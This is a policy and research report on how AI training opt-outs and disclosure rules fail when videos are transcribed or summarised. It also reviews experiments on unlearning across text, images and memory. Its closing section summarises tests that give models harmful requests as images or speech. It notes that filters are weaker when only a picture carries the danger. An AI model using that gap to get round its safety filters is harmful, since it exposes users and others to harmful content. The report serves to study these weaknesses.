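Licences often go missing as datasets are copied, but developers may also have to respect opt-out signals and disclose what they trained on. If someone transcribes a restricted video and a developer trains on the transcript, none of the opt-out signals in common use would reach that developer. EU copyright law probably still protects the words, because a reservation of rights applies to the work rather than the file. Disclosure rules in the EU and California might reveal which website the text came from, but they don't clearly require the developer to disclose that it was once video.

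### Signals tied to a location

A website's owner sets its location-based opt-out signals. Unit-based signals, also called asset-based, let a creator mark a particular work, as IAPP explains.

Besides robots.txt, site owners can use ai.txt, a similar file that the company Spawning introduced in 2023. It lets them set different rules for different media, so an owner could refuse AI training on videos but allow it on text. This would arguably also allow training on the site's own video transcripts.

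The TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is more specific to European law. French publishers developed it through a community group at the W3C, a web standards body, but it is not an official W3C standard. A site can state that it reserves mining rights in a file, in a page's code or in the header sent with a page. According to the W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, the statement can also give developers a contact and a list of available licences.

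Newer signals work much the same way. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes one, from the internet company Cloudflare, that adds AI preferences to robots.txt, and another, Really Simple Licensing, that directs crawlers to a file of licence terms.

All of these signals fail when someone posts a copy on another site. If a fan posts a transcript of a university lecture to a forum, the crawler checks the forum's robots.txt, not the university's.

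Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a crawler applies the preferences in force when it fetches a page. A change takes effect only once the crawler has fetched both the new robots.txt and the page again, so the 2020 preferences would still apply to a dataset compiled in 2020, even if the site later changed them.

Many creators can't use location-based signals. An actor has no control over a streaming service's robots.txt, and often none over the film file. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, complains that the European Commission's survey on opt-outs did not ask how to serve people in this position. Developers have a related problem, since a robots.txt file shows only that the server's operator objects, and the operator may not own the work.

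### Signals tied to a file

A unit-based signal is stored in the file, so it can survive a move to another site. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has written a standard statement for this purpose, the training and data-mining assertion. A creator can separately allow, forbid, or set conditions on data mining, training a generative model, training other models, and using the file as a model's input. Software stores these choices in a signed provenance record attached to the file.

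The technology trade group CCIA opposes requiring developers to follow CAWG's protocol. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on its policy blog, the group objects that metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped and can't reliably show who owns a work. The German industry association Bitkom (2026) adds that such metadata goes out of date. If a photographer changes her preference, copies already in circulation still carry the old one.

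Transcribing a video drops the opt-out even if every platform preserves metadata, because the transcription software writes a new file. A transcriber could add a notice by hand, but the original signature would still cover only the video. Using both robots.txt and CAWG's assertion therefore doesn't protect a publisher once a stranger posts a transcript.

### The AI Preferences drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been trying to standardise AI preferences since January 2025. It planned to finish that August but later moved the date to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. A "last call", the review meant to confirm that a group agrees on a draft, failed in 2025. According to slides by the IETF group's chairs, many new participants had joined and the disagreements were stronger than they had seemed. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious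 terms, but IETF (2026) minutes record little progress between meetings.

The September 2026 vocabulary by Keller and Thomson still lacks consensus. Its three categories are AI training, AI use and search. A publisher that objects to training would write "train-ai=n".

AI use, a term added since the August draft, means using an asset as input to a generative model when the user did not directly provide it. Running thousands of downloaded videos through a vision-language model to get written descriptions seems to qualify. A publisher could therefore object to the conversion itself, before anyone trains on the descriptions.

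Automatic transcription is a less clear case, because Keller and Thomson define a generative model as one used to generate "synthetic content", and a transcript mostly repeats what someone said. Typing out the speech by hand is certainly not covered. In every case, the preference affects only the person who makes the conversion. A developer who later downloads the descriptions receives a different asset, which has no preference unless someone adds one.

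The September draft also includes a proposed section that would require a developer that follows a preference about training to convey that preference when distributing the trained model. The developer could either list the preferences of the training data or state which uses are consistent with them. The group has not decided whether to keep the section.

This is the closest the drafts come to making a preference follow derived data, but it applies only to models. A company that distributes a model trained on a video would have to pass on the video's preference, but a person who publishes a word-for-word transcript would not, even though the transcript contains far more of the original. The IETF could fix this by asking anyone who converts an asset to pass on its preferences with the converted version.

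Even a finished standard would only communicate preferences, and each country's law would determine what happens if a developer ignores them. In the US, a federal judge has held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention.

### What Article 4(3) reserves

The EU gives opt-outs more legal force. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for commercial data mining of lawfully accessible works, but under Article 4(3) the exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use of the work "in an appropriate manner". For content publicly available online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example.

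In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) states that developers of general-purpose AI models need the rights holder's permission to mine a work whose rights have been properly reserved. The AI Act also requires these developers to have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations. A company that ignores them risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

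A reservation under Article 4(3) covers the use of a work, and nothing in the article's wording limits the reservation to one file or web address. A lecture is the same literary work whether spoken or written down, so there is a good argument that a reservation placed on a video of the lecture also covers the transcript.

The developer's best reply is that the reservation must also be made in an appropriate manner. A crawler that finds the transcript on a site with no opt-out has no practical way to discover the opt-out on the video. A court might well decide that the lecturer properly reserved her rights in the video but did not appropriately warn people who found the text.

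The lecturer's case would be stronger against a developer that downloaded a dataset called YouTube Subtitles that includes video IDs, because that developer knows where the words came from and can check. She might also argue that an unauthorised transcript was never lawfully accessible, in which case she wouldn't need an opt-out.

Article 4(3) is irrelevant to a developer that copies a summary containing only the lecture's ideas, because that copying needs no copyright permission. Whoever made the summary with software probably copied the lecture and may have needed permission, but that doesn't necessarily make the developer liable.

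### The LAION rulings

The main court rulings on what counts as machine-readable come from Hamburg. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, over a photo it had downloaded in 2021 from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms banned automated downloading. LAION was building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs and used the photo to check whether its caption was accurate.

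In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Article 3, a separate scientific research exception that does not allow opt-outs. But the court suggested that the agency's ban could be machine-readable even though it was written in ordinary language, because language models can interpret such text.

The Higher Regional Court disagreed on that point in December 2025, holding that software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to skip the content automatically. The agency's wording did not meet this test with the technology available in 2021, so LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as the research exception. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists a further appeal as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

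The court judged the notice by the technology of 2021, so the ruling may not help a developer that scrapes a site today, when language models can easily read website terms. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on otherwise identical facts from 2025.

Other European courts have set different standards. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation, while in 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban written on an ordinary web page. Neither case was about AI training.

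If plain language is enough to reserve rights, a speaker could make a reservation survive transcription by saying it aloud. A lecturer might begin by saying, "I reserve all rights to text and data mining." A verbatim transcript would then contain her opt-out, though anyone could cut the sentence and a summary would almost certainly omit it. This is a poor standard, because no court has ruled on a spoken reservation and a crawler would have to search the text of every document for objections. It would still work better for transcripts than metadata that stays with the video.

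The EU's highest court may not clarify much of this soon. The Commission has told Parliament that the Court of Justice will interpret Article 4 in a case between Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, and Google. But in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser proposes rejecting the questions about training as hypothetical, because he found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He analysed training under the Article 4 exception anyway, but the court doesn't have to follow him.

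### The EU code of practice

In July 2025, the Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter is worded mainly around crawling. Companies that sign it commit to copying only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*). Their crawlers must also follow robots.txt and other suitable opt-out protocols.

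A signatory that crawls a video site must therefore respect that site's opt-out, and if it crawls a forum where someone has posted a video's transcript, it must respect the forum's opt-out. These commitments mostly don't apply if it downloads a dataset that an outsider compiled, because neither the company nor anyone working for it did the crawling.

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, would have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind other people's datasets had followed robots.txt. The final code dropped this duty. It would have made developers ask where a dataset came from, but it would not have solved the problem of transcripts, since a crawler can obey every robots.txt file it finds and still collect a transcript of a restricted video.

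The AI Act is broader than the code. According to the European Commission, it requires developers to have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations, whether or not they crawled the data themselves. A signatory that buys a dataset of transcripts could follow the code's crawling rules and still have an inadequate policy, although it is unclear how much checking the law requires.

The Commission also wants to publish a list of protocols that developers should recognise beyond robots.txt. It has assessed seven, but rights holders and developers disagreed strongly, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*. A workshop in June 2026 did not settle the matter, and the Commission delayed the next one. CCIA complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the process. A longer list would help developers notice opt-out signals on original works,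 but adding TDMRep or CAWG would not make their signals carry over to transcripts of those works.

### Would the EU's public summary reveal a video source?

The Commission's template for the public summary of training content requires only a broad size range for each modality. The developer describes its data sources in a separate list, which covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.

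Transcripts would presumably count as text. The middle size range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so it would reveal almost nothing about them. The roughly nine billion words in OpenAI's reported YouTube transcripts could easily go unnoticed in that range.

The list of sources is more useful. For crawled data, most developers have to name the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content collected. YouTube would probably appear if a company took a million hours from it, but readers still wouldn't know whether the company used videos, captions, comments or all three.

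A developer must name the large public datasets it uses. The name "YouTube Subtitles" would reveal the data's origin, but readers would have to look up the components of "the Pile" to learn where its text came from. In many cases, private datasets need only a general description, so a company that buys transcripts from a contractor could probably describe them as conversational text without mentioning video.

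The template's section on synthetic data covers data that a developer generates with AI models, or has someone generate for it, particularly for distillation. The developer must identify the models used. This would reveal that GPT-4V generated a set of descriptions, but not necessarily that they described cookery videos. It is doubtful whether an automatic transcript counts as synthetic data, since the speaker chose the words and the model only transcribed them.

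Disclosure rules could close much of this gap by requiring developers to state how much of their text came from audio or video and who converted it. This would be easy for developers that run their own transcription, since they already have the information, but harder for those that scrape the open web, where transcripts are mixed with other text.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required public documentation of training data since January 2026. It covers generative AI, which the law defines as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content, such as text, images, video, and audio", as quoted in the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025). "Derived" here describes the model's output, not how its training data was prepared.

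Developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether they used synthetic data. They must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and why.

AB 2013 has an advantage over the EU template because transcription fits naturally under modification. A developer that turns videos into text for training arguably has to disclose it. But the law refers to changes made by the developer, so it would not cover captions that YouTube generated or subtitles that volunteers extracted from discs. The summary also only has to be high-level, so a developer might comply by writing "We converted data into formats suitable for training", without revealing to filmmakers that it had transcribed videos.

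The California and EU disclosure rules could help a creator decide whom to ask or sue, but neither requires the item-by-item records the creator would need to find a particular lecture.

### Is it workable to honour every derived copy?

Developers object that opt-outs are already hard to follow for original files. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told the British government that neither the EU's opt-out nor the one proposed in the UK was workable, and blamed the lack of clear and scalable technical standards in the EU. Extending opt-outs to derived copies would be harder still, because a developer would have to recognise that a page of text came from a video, find the video, work out who owned it and check whether the owner had opted out, perhaps billions of times. Quoting a few sentences from a film might also trigger a false match.

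A registry that identifies works by their content could do part of this, and a feasibility study the Commission published in July 2026 supports one. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, rights holders would register a digital fingerprint calculated from the work using the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). A developer would calculate fingerprints for its own data and look for matches.

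The study found that a fingerprint stays stable across "format conversions and near-identical copies". This improves on metadata because a match doesn't depend on anyone having preserved a label. But the finding doesn't extend to a change of modality, because ISCC calculates its content codes separately for text, images, audio and video. A film compressed into a different video format should still match, but its transcript would get a text code unlike the film's.

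Rights holders could get around this by registering the script or captions alongside the video. A close transcript would then probably match even with a few errors, but a summary or a thorough rewrite probably would not. Perhaps it shouldn't, since it may contain nothing that copyright protects.

In its assessment of existing opt-out tools, Bitkom objects that looking up each item is too slow for data collected across the whole web. This seems overstated. If each lookup took a millisecond, one process could check 5.85 billion items in about 68 days, and a hundred processes could do it in less than a day. Developers already compare documents on this scale to remove duplicates.

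Bitkom's stronger objection is that, without proper identity checks, anyone could register someone else's work. The proposed EU registry would not rule on ownership disputes, and under Keller and Thomson's draft, when two preferences conflict, the more restrictive one applies. A false registration could therefore override the real owner's permission.

STM, an association of academic publishers, also warns in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive and still not ensure that AI companies comply. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) nevertheless supports an EU registry along with a common opt-out standard. According to Preiss's *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (2026), the Commission's feasibility study recommends starting with a pilot, in which a central search tool would connect registries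 run by industry or national bodies. The Commission has not committed to building it.

A duty of inquiry would take less work than tracing every sentence, because a developer could check each dataset once. The developer would ask the supplier where the text came from, whether anyone had converted it from another modality, and whether the originals carried opt-outs. If a dataset kept its video IDs or links, the developer could also check YouTube's training setting for each video.

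This would work well for curated datasets but badly for text scraped from forums, where there is no supplier to ask. It would also need a rule for suppliers who don't know where their data came from. If "unknown" is an acceptable answer, suppliers have a reason to keep poor records, but banning all data of unknown origin would harm university groups most. A sensible compromise would require more checking for large datasets and for text that obviously began as speech, such as timestamped subtitles. Developers are right that nobody can honour an opt-out on every derived copy, but they have a much weaker excuse when a dataset's name or file format shows that it came from video.

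### Signals and rules against four conversions

The table shows the likely result when an outsider converts a restricted video and a developer finds or downloads only the converted copy. For the two disclosure rules, it shows what the public would learn. Re-hosting means posting the same video file at another address.

| Signal or rule | Re-hosting | Transcription | Summary | Synthetic rewriting |
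|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, ai.txt, TDMRep | Lost unless the new site repeats it | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| CAWG metadata | Survives if nobody strips it | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| AI Preferences drafts | Lost unless repeated or embedded | No rule for passing it on | No rule for passing it on | No rule for passing it on |
| Proposed fingerprint registry | Should match | Matches only if the owner registered the text too | Unlikely to match | Unlikely to match |
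| Article 4(3) | Probably applies if the developer could detect the opt-out | Same as for re-hosting | Applies only if protected expression remains | Applies only if protected expression remains |
| EU code of practice | Covers signals on the new site if the developer crawls it | Same as for re-hosting | Same as for re-hosting | Same as for re-hosting |
| EU training summary | May name the new site or dataset | May name the site or dataset, but counts the data as text | Same as for transcription | Names the generating model only if the developer commissioned the rewrite |
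| AB 2013 | Sources in general terms | Sources in general terms; an outsider's conversion need not appear | Same as for transcription | May disclose that the developer used synthetic data |

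## Experiments on unlearning in one modality and testing in another

Opt-outs are of little use once a developer has trained on someone's data, so the person has to ask for machine unlearning instead. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, unlearning usually worked better on questions in the form used for the unlearning training than on the same questions in another form. For example, vision-language models trained to forget facts about people identified by name could still answer most of the questions when shown a photo instead.

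Unlearning also doesn't remove copies that a company stores outside the model, such as the photos and notes an AI assistant keeps about its user. The company has to find and delete those separately.

### How unlearning works

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without the data, but this is usually too expensive. Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey of the field, define successful unlearning by comparison with that ideal. For any result R that someone might check, whether an answer or a property of the weights, the following should hold:

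P(retrained model gives R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model gives R) + δ

It should also hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart, and if both are zero, it is impossible.

Most methods for multimodal models come with no such guarantee. Many train the existing model a little more, with a different goal. Gradient ascent, for example, moves the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training, making a passage less probable instead of more. It has no natural stopping point, so it can keep lowering the probability until the model gets worse at everything.

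Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. If p₀ is the probability the original model gave a passage and p is the probability now, NPO minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As p falls far below p₀, this approaches zero and the pressure on the weights fades.

A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer a false passage over a true one. Refusal training pairs questions about the subject with answers such as "I don't know". Developers also use unlearning to make models refuse dangerous requests, but the experiments here are mainly about forgetting facts.

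### UNLINK-VL

A user can ask a vision-language model where Taylor Swift was born, or show it her photo and ask where the person in it was born. If the model always worked out the name first and then looked up the birthplace, breaking the link between the name and the birthplace would prevent it from answering either question.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* with a benchmark called UNLINK-VL. They chose 250 subjects, including people, landmarks and films, that the models recognised both by name and by picture. This check matters because a model that never knew a fact would appear to have forgotten it. The facts came from Wikidata, a free database.

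Every question and training passage has a text version, which names the subject, and an image version, which shows a picture instead. Text-only unlearning uses sentences such as "Taylor Swift was born in West Reading", while image-and-text unlearning pairs her photo with the same sentence about "the person in the picture". The two kinds of training differ only in how they identify the subject. The researchers tested with a different photo from the one used in training, so a model could not do well just by forgetting one image.

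"Modality Laundering" tests gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and refusal training on three open models: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered questions about the facts it was supposed to forget, after full fine-tuning (training that can change all of the model's weights).

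| Method | Text-only unlearning, text questions | Text-only unlearning, image questions | Image-and-text unlearning, image questions | Image-and-text unlearning, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

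NPO caused the most forgetting. Text-only unlearning with NPO cut accuracy on text questions from 85.1 to 49.8 percent, a relative drop of 41.5 percent. Accuracy on image questions fell from 82.6 to 71.0 percent, a relative drop of 14.0 percent. The relative drop was therefore 27.4 percentage points smaller on image questions than on text questions.

Image-and-text unlearning transferred better across modalities. Accuracy fell from 82.6 to 45.2 percent on image questions, a relative drop of 45.3 percent, and from 85.1 to 62.9 percent on text questions, a relative drop of 26.1 percent. The relative drop was therefore 19.2 percentage points smaller on text questions.

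These were the largest penalties for the 8B model. Liu and colleagues also tested each method with LoRA, a gentler technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Averaged over all eight combinations, the penalty was 21.2 points from text to images and 12.2 points from images to text. The penalties were smaller on the 32B model, which they trained only with LoRA, but were again larger from text to images (14.0 to 16.2 points) than from images to text (6.3 to 10.3 points).

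Even the 14.0 percent drop may overstate how well text-only unlearning carried over to images. The same training also reduced accuracy on image questions about other subjects, which the model was supposed to remember, from 80.8 to 68.9 percent, a relative drop of 14.7 percent. Since accuracy fell no more on the facts to forget than on the facts to keep, the apparent transfer could just be general damage. With LoRA, accuracy fell slightly more on the facts to forget, by 8.7 percent against 6.6. Image-and-text unlearning was clearly more selective on text questions, where accuracy fell by 26.1 percent on the facts to forget and 15.2 percent on the others.

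For example, after text-only NPO, the model answered the text question about Taylor Swift's birthplace with "I don't know the exact location." But when given her photo, it answered "West Reading".

The forgetting was also far from complete within one modality. After text-only NPO, the model correctly answered 55.6 percent of reworded text questions, compared with 49.8 percent of the originals. It also correctly answered 53.1 percent of two-step questions, such as which state someone's birthplace is in, down from 69.7 percent.

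A company that checked its unlearning only with text questions would therefore greatly overestimate how well it had worked. Users can choose whichever form of question works, and the easier form still succeeded 71.0 percent of the time after text-only unlearning and 62.9 percent after image-and-text unlearning. Both rates are far above the insignificant chance that the EDPB's standard for an anonymous model allows. Facts about celebrities are probably unusually hard to remove, though, because they appear so often in training data. A private person's details might be easier to remove.

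### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

Liu and colleagues used facts the models had already learned, so they couldn't tell whether a model had learned a birthplace from articles, captioned photos or both. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100 people. They gave each person a name, 100 generated portraits and 100 written descriptions of their appearance, and kept one more portrait and description of each person for testing. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to name the people from the descriptions and another to name them from the portraits.

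What the model learned in one modality carried over only partly to the other. In runs that also taught the model some extra facts, the copy trained on descriptions could name everyone from a new description but only about 36 percent from a portrait. The copy trained on portraits could name everyone from a new portrait and 62 to 68 percent from a description. Larger models (12 and 27 billion parameters) were more accurate in both modalities, but a similar proportion of what they learned carried over.

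Next, Wen and colleagues made each copy unlearn the names. Gradient ascent was hard to tune and damaged the model too much, so they trained the copies on wrong names instead. They tried all four combinations:

- When the model had learned from descriptions and unlearned with descriptions, accuracy fell by similar amounts on descriptions and portraits.
- When it had learned from portraits and unlearned with portraits, accuracy again fell by similar amounts.
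- When it had learned from portraits but unlearned with descriptions, it mostly lost the ability to name people from descriptions and could still name them from portraits.
- When it had learned from descriptions but unlearned with portraits, the effect on descriptions was much weaker than the effect on portraits.

This suggests that developers should unlearn data in the modality the model learned it from. If the same is true of speech, a developer that trained on a lecture's transcript should unlearn the transcript, and a developer that doesn't know which version its model learned from should unlearn both the transcript and the recording.

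But the UNLINK-VL results don't fit this rule well. Models presumably learn most facts about celebrities from text, so text-only unlearning should have carried over well to photos, but it carried over worse than image-and-text unlearning. Differences between the experiments might explain this. Wen and colleagues overwrote names with false ones, whereas NPO makes a true passage less probable. Wen and colleagues' text questions also described a person's appearance, while those in UNLINK-VL gave the name. The rule is a reasonable guess until someone runs the UNLINK-VL methods on facts with a known origin.

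Another result from Wen and colleagues helps explain why unlearning a name may not stop a model from answering questions about a photo. They trained a model to name people from descriptions and, separately, to give each named person's favourite number. It did both almost perfectly, but when asked for the favourite number directly from a description, it was right only 11 percent of the time. So models don't reliably go from a person's appearance to a name and then to a fact. When a model does answer from a photo, it may be using a connection that doesn't depend on the name.

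### Unlearning text and image questions together

The obvious solution is to train on both kinds of question. *CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a new method of the same name, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, and UMU-Bench, a benchmark made up mostly of profiles of invented people. The table shows accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions after the model had unlearned 5 percent of the profiles.

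| Method | Facts to forget, image questions | Facts to forget, text questions | Facts to keep, image questions | Facts to keep, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88% | 74% | 90% | 71% |
| NPO on image questions | 44% | 68% | 54% | 70% |
| NPO on both | 40% | 32% | 45% | 40% |
| CAUSE | 14% | 20% | 82% | 63% |

NPO on image questions alone barely affected answers to text questions. Transfer from images to text was much weaker here than in UNLINK-VL, so unlearning with images is not a reliable way to remove a fact from text answers. NPO on image questions also damaged answers to image questions about people the model was supposed to remember. Training on both kinds of question reduced the difference between modalities, but the model lost almost half of what it should have kept.

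CAUSE does better because it acts at a point that both kinds of question share. Li and colleagues found that asking about a fact by name and by picture put the model into different internal states, but in both cases the model has to move from reading the question to writing the answer. CAUSE leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds small trainable corrections to its internal state from that point onward. Training focuses on whichever modality has more left to forget and penalises changes to answers about other people.

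The gap doesn't close completely. In a separate check of 149 facts, about 30 could still be recovered through text or images. For 21 of these, only one of the two worked, so testing a single modality would have missed some of them. The table's percentages for forgotten facts appear to be based on only 50 questions.

The best mixture of training examples may depend on the task. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) tested different proportions of text, images and combined examples on two datasets, one of which consisted of Covid memes. Unlearning generally worked best with a lot of text and some combined examples, and text alone was usually less effective than a mixture.

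Sometimes unlearning should remove only one of the two routes to a fact. Someone whose workplace is public may still not want a model to reveal it to a stranger who photographs them on the street. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such cases, VKCR, which stops a model from giving the information in response to a chosen image but still lets it answer text questions. This would count as a failure by UNLINK-VL's standard. Someone who requests unlearning therefore needs to specify whether they want the model to forget a fact or to stop linking it to a face.

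### Audio and video

There is much less evidence on sound and video. Sarwar and colleagues call unlearning in these modalities "comparatively underexplored". Of the 14 benchmarks they list as representative, only one is specifically about audio. It tests whether a speech system can forget one speaker while still understanding what other people want. Another covers several modalities, including audio and video, and the remaining 12 cover images, alone or with text.

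None of the 14 is listed as testing whether a model that has unlearned a transcript can still answer questions about the recording, or the reverse. This is the most important missing experiment for modality laundering, since many of the known cases involve speech turned into text. Judging by the results for names and photos, some knowledge would probably survive, but they are little help in estimating how much. Unlearning might carry over better between a transcript and a recording because they contain the same words, whereas a name and a photo have nothing obvious in common.

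Existing audio experiments often address a different question. In *Preserving Cross-Modal Stability for Visual Unlearning in Multimodal Scenarios*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether unlearning images reduces a model's accuracy on audio. They used small classifiers that recognise digits from handwritten images paired with recordings of spoken digits. After they used one existing method to unlearn 5 percent of the images, accuracy on audio alone fell from about 34 percent to 10 percent, which is no better than guessing among ten digits.

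A model retrained from scratch without those images got only 16 percent on audio. Retraining is the ideal that unlearning tries to match, so much of what looks like severe damage may come from the unstable test system. The experiment is a warning about side effects in small models, but it doesn't show how a large speech model would behave.

### Copies in an AI assistant's memory

Many AI assistants store notes, photos and past conversations in a database and look them up when they answer. None of this has to be in the model's weights, so a company can remove it by deleting records, though finding all of them is difficult. The transcripts that Amazon allegedly kept after customers deleted Alexa recordings were stored records of this kind.

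In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured how often someone could recover a deleted fact from what remained. They invented 113 users with 20 facts each, such as where a user lived or what they owned, and generated photos to match the facts for 38 of the users. They then deleted the text of 300 facts and asked a vision-language model about them. Three other models judged whether each answer revealed the deleted fact.

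| What the model could still use | Deleted facts recovered |
|---|---|
| The photos attached to the deleted fact | 48.7% |
| Text about the user's other facts | 18.3% |
| Photos attached to the user's other facts | 12.0% |
| Those photos after a further check for related images | 2.0% |
| Photos of unrelated users | 0.3% |
| Nothing | 0.0% |

The first row shows the clearest failure. An assistant that deletes only the text leaves the same fact in the photo. This is also the easiest problem to fix, because if the system records which photos belong to which note, it can delete them together.

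The second and third rows are about inference from other data. One user had asked the assistant to forget that they liked diving in warm tropical water. The model inferred this preference from their remaining photos, which included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. Of the 36 facts it recovered from photos in this way, 17 could not be recovered from the remaining text, so a company that searched only its text records would miss them.

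Wang and Zhang count any such recovery as a failure to forget, which is strict, since people who ask an assistant to forget a preference may still want to keep their holiday photos. The further check, in which a model looked for photos related to the deleted fact, reduced recovery to 2.0 percent but removed 21 percent of the remaining photos. Five of the six facts recovered after the check had not been recovered before it, which Wang and Zhang attribute to the removal of distracting photos or to inconsistent judging. The true remaining leakage may therefore be close to zero. The legal right to erasure probably doesn't require a company to delete every photo from which someone could guess a deleted fact.

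Wang and Zhang also tested Mem0, a memory system that companies use in their products. After they told Mem0 to forget each fact, the model recovered 16.3 percent of the facts. This figure includes both facts guessed from photos and any facts read from text that Mem0 failed to delete, and the test can't separate the two. When they replaced the generated pictures with stock photos, the recovery rate with direct access to the photos was 10.6 percent, close to the 12.0 percent with generated pictures. But they picked the stock photos by searching for the text of each fact, so real photo albums might reveal more or less.

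Deleting records worked far better than telling a model to ignore them. In text-only tests, systems that deleted the relevant notes revealed less than 1 percent of the facts when asked directly, while a system that kept the whole conversation and only told the model to forget revealed 17.0 percent.

A company that stores a user's notes and also trains a model on them has to both delete the notes and make the model unlearn them. It can check the deletion by searching its database for remaining copies, but it can't search the model's weights for a fact such as a birthplace, so it usually has to judge from the model's answers whether the unlearning worked.

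### Has the model forgotten, or does it just not answer?

A wrong answer or a refusal is weak evidence that a model no longer contains a fact. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model what to say and may leave the fact intact. CAUSE has a similar limit because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone with access to them could remove the corrections and get the old answers back. CAUSE could still help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it would be a poor way to remove personal data from a model that people can download.

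Some wrong answers also suggest that part of the knowledge remains. After image-and-text gradient ascent with LoRA, the model in UNLINK-VL gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Philadelphia, which is wrong but in the right state.

Models that write out their reasoning can reveal a fact there even if they leave it out of the final answer. Li and colleagues checked for this when they tested VKCR. An existing method, R²MU, reduced the similarity between the model's final answers and the correct ones from 73 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but the score for sensitive information in its reasoning fell only from 99 to 54. VKCR lowered the reasoning score to 35. Li and colleagues describe forgetting in their work as "behavioral rather than mechanistic", meaning that they measured what the model revealed and don't claim to have erased anything inside it.

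In a separate experiment on memorisation, Wen and colleagues found that a model can keep an even subtler trace of data it doesn't repeat. They trained a model to name people in photos, some of which had the person's favourite number printed on them. The model almost never gave a number when asked for it. But after 100 rounds of training, its performance on the naming task differed slightly depending on whether a photo carried the right number or someone else's. A membership inference test based on this difference scored about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

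Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the targeted data would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues couldn't do this because they didn't have Qwen and Llama's training data. Researchers can make the comparison in experiments with invented people by training a new copy of the model without the facts about them. But a handful of facts added at the end of training may be easier to remove than facts a model has seen thousands of times.

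All of these unlearning experiments used open models, because outsiders can't change the weights of a closed one. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the same tests on their own models, and their results might be better or worse.

The questions also mostly have short factual answers, which suits privacy better than copyright. A songwriter cares less about whether a model knows who wrote a song than about whether it can reproduce the lyrics. Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, come closer to what a copyright owner would want to test. They invented 20 characters and logos and showed them in different settings and forms, such as action figures and T-shirt prints, so that a model can't pass by forgetting a single picture. Their scoring also checks for paraphrases of the original. But they still mostly test what a model can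 say about a character, and a model that has forgotten a character's name and powers might still be able to describe its appearance closely enough for someone to draw it.

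## Tests of safety filters across text, images and speech

Safety filters seem to hold up better than factual unlearning when content is converted to another modality, at least in simple tests. In 2026, researchers gave six models the same 200 harmful requests in several modalities. Most of the models refused a request shown as an image or read aloud about as often as a typed one. Filters are weaker when the words are harmless and the danger is clear only from a picture.

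### Three kinds of filter

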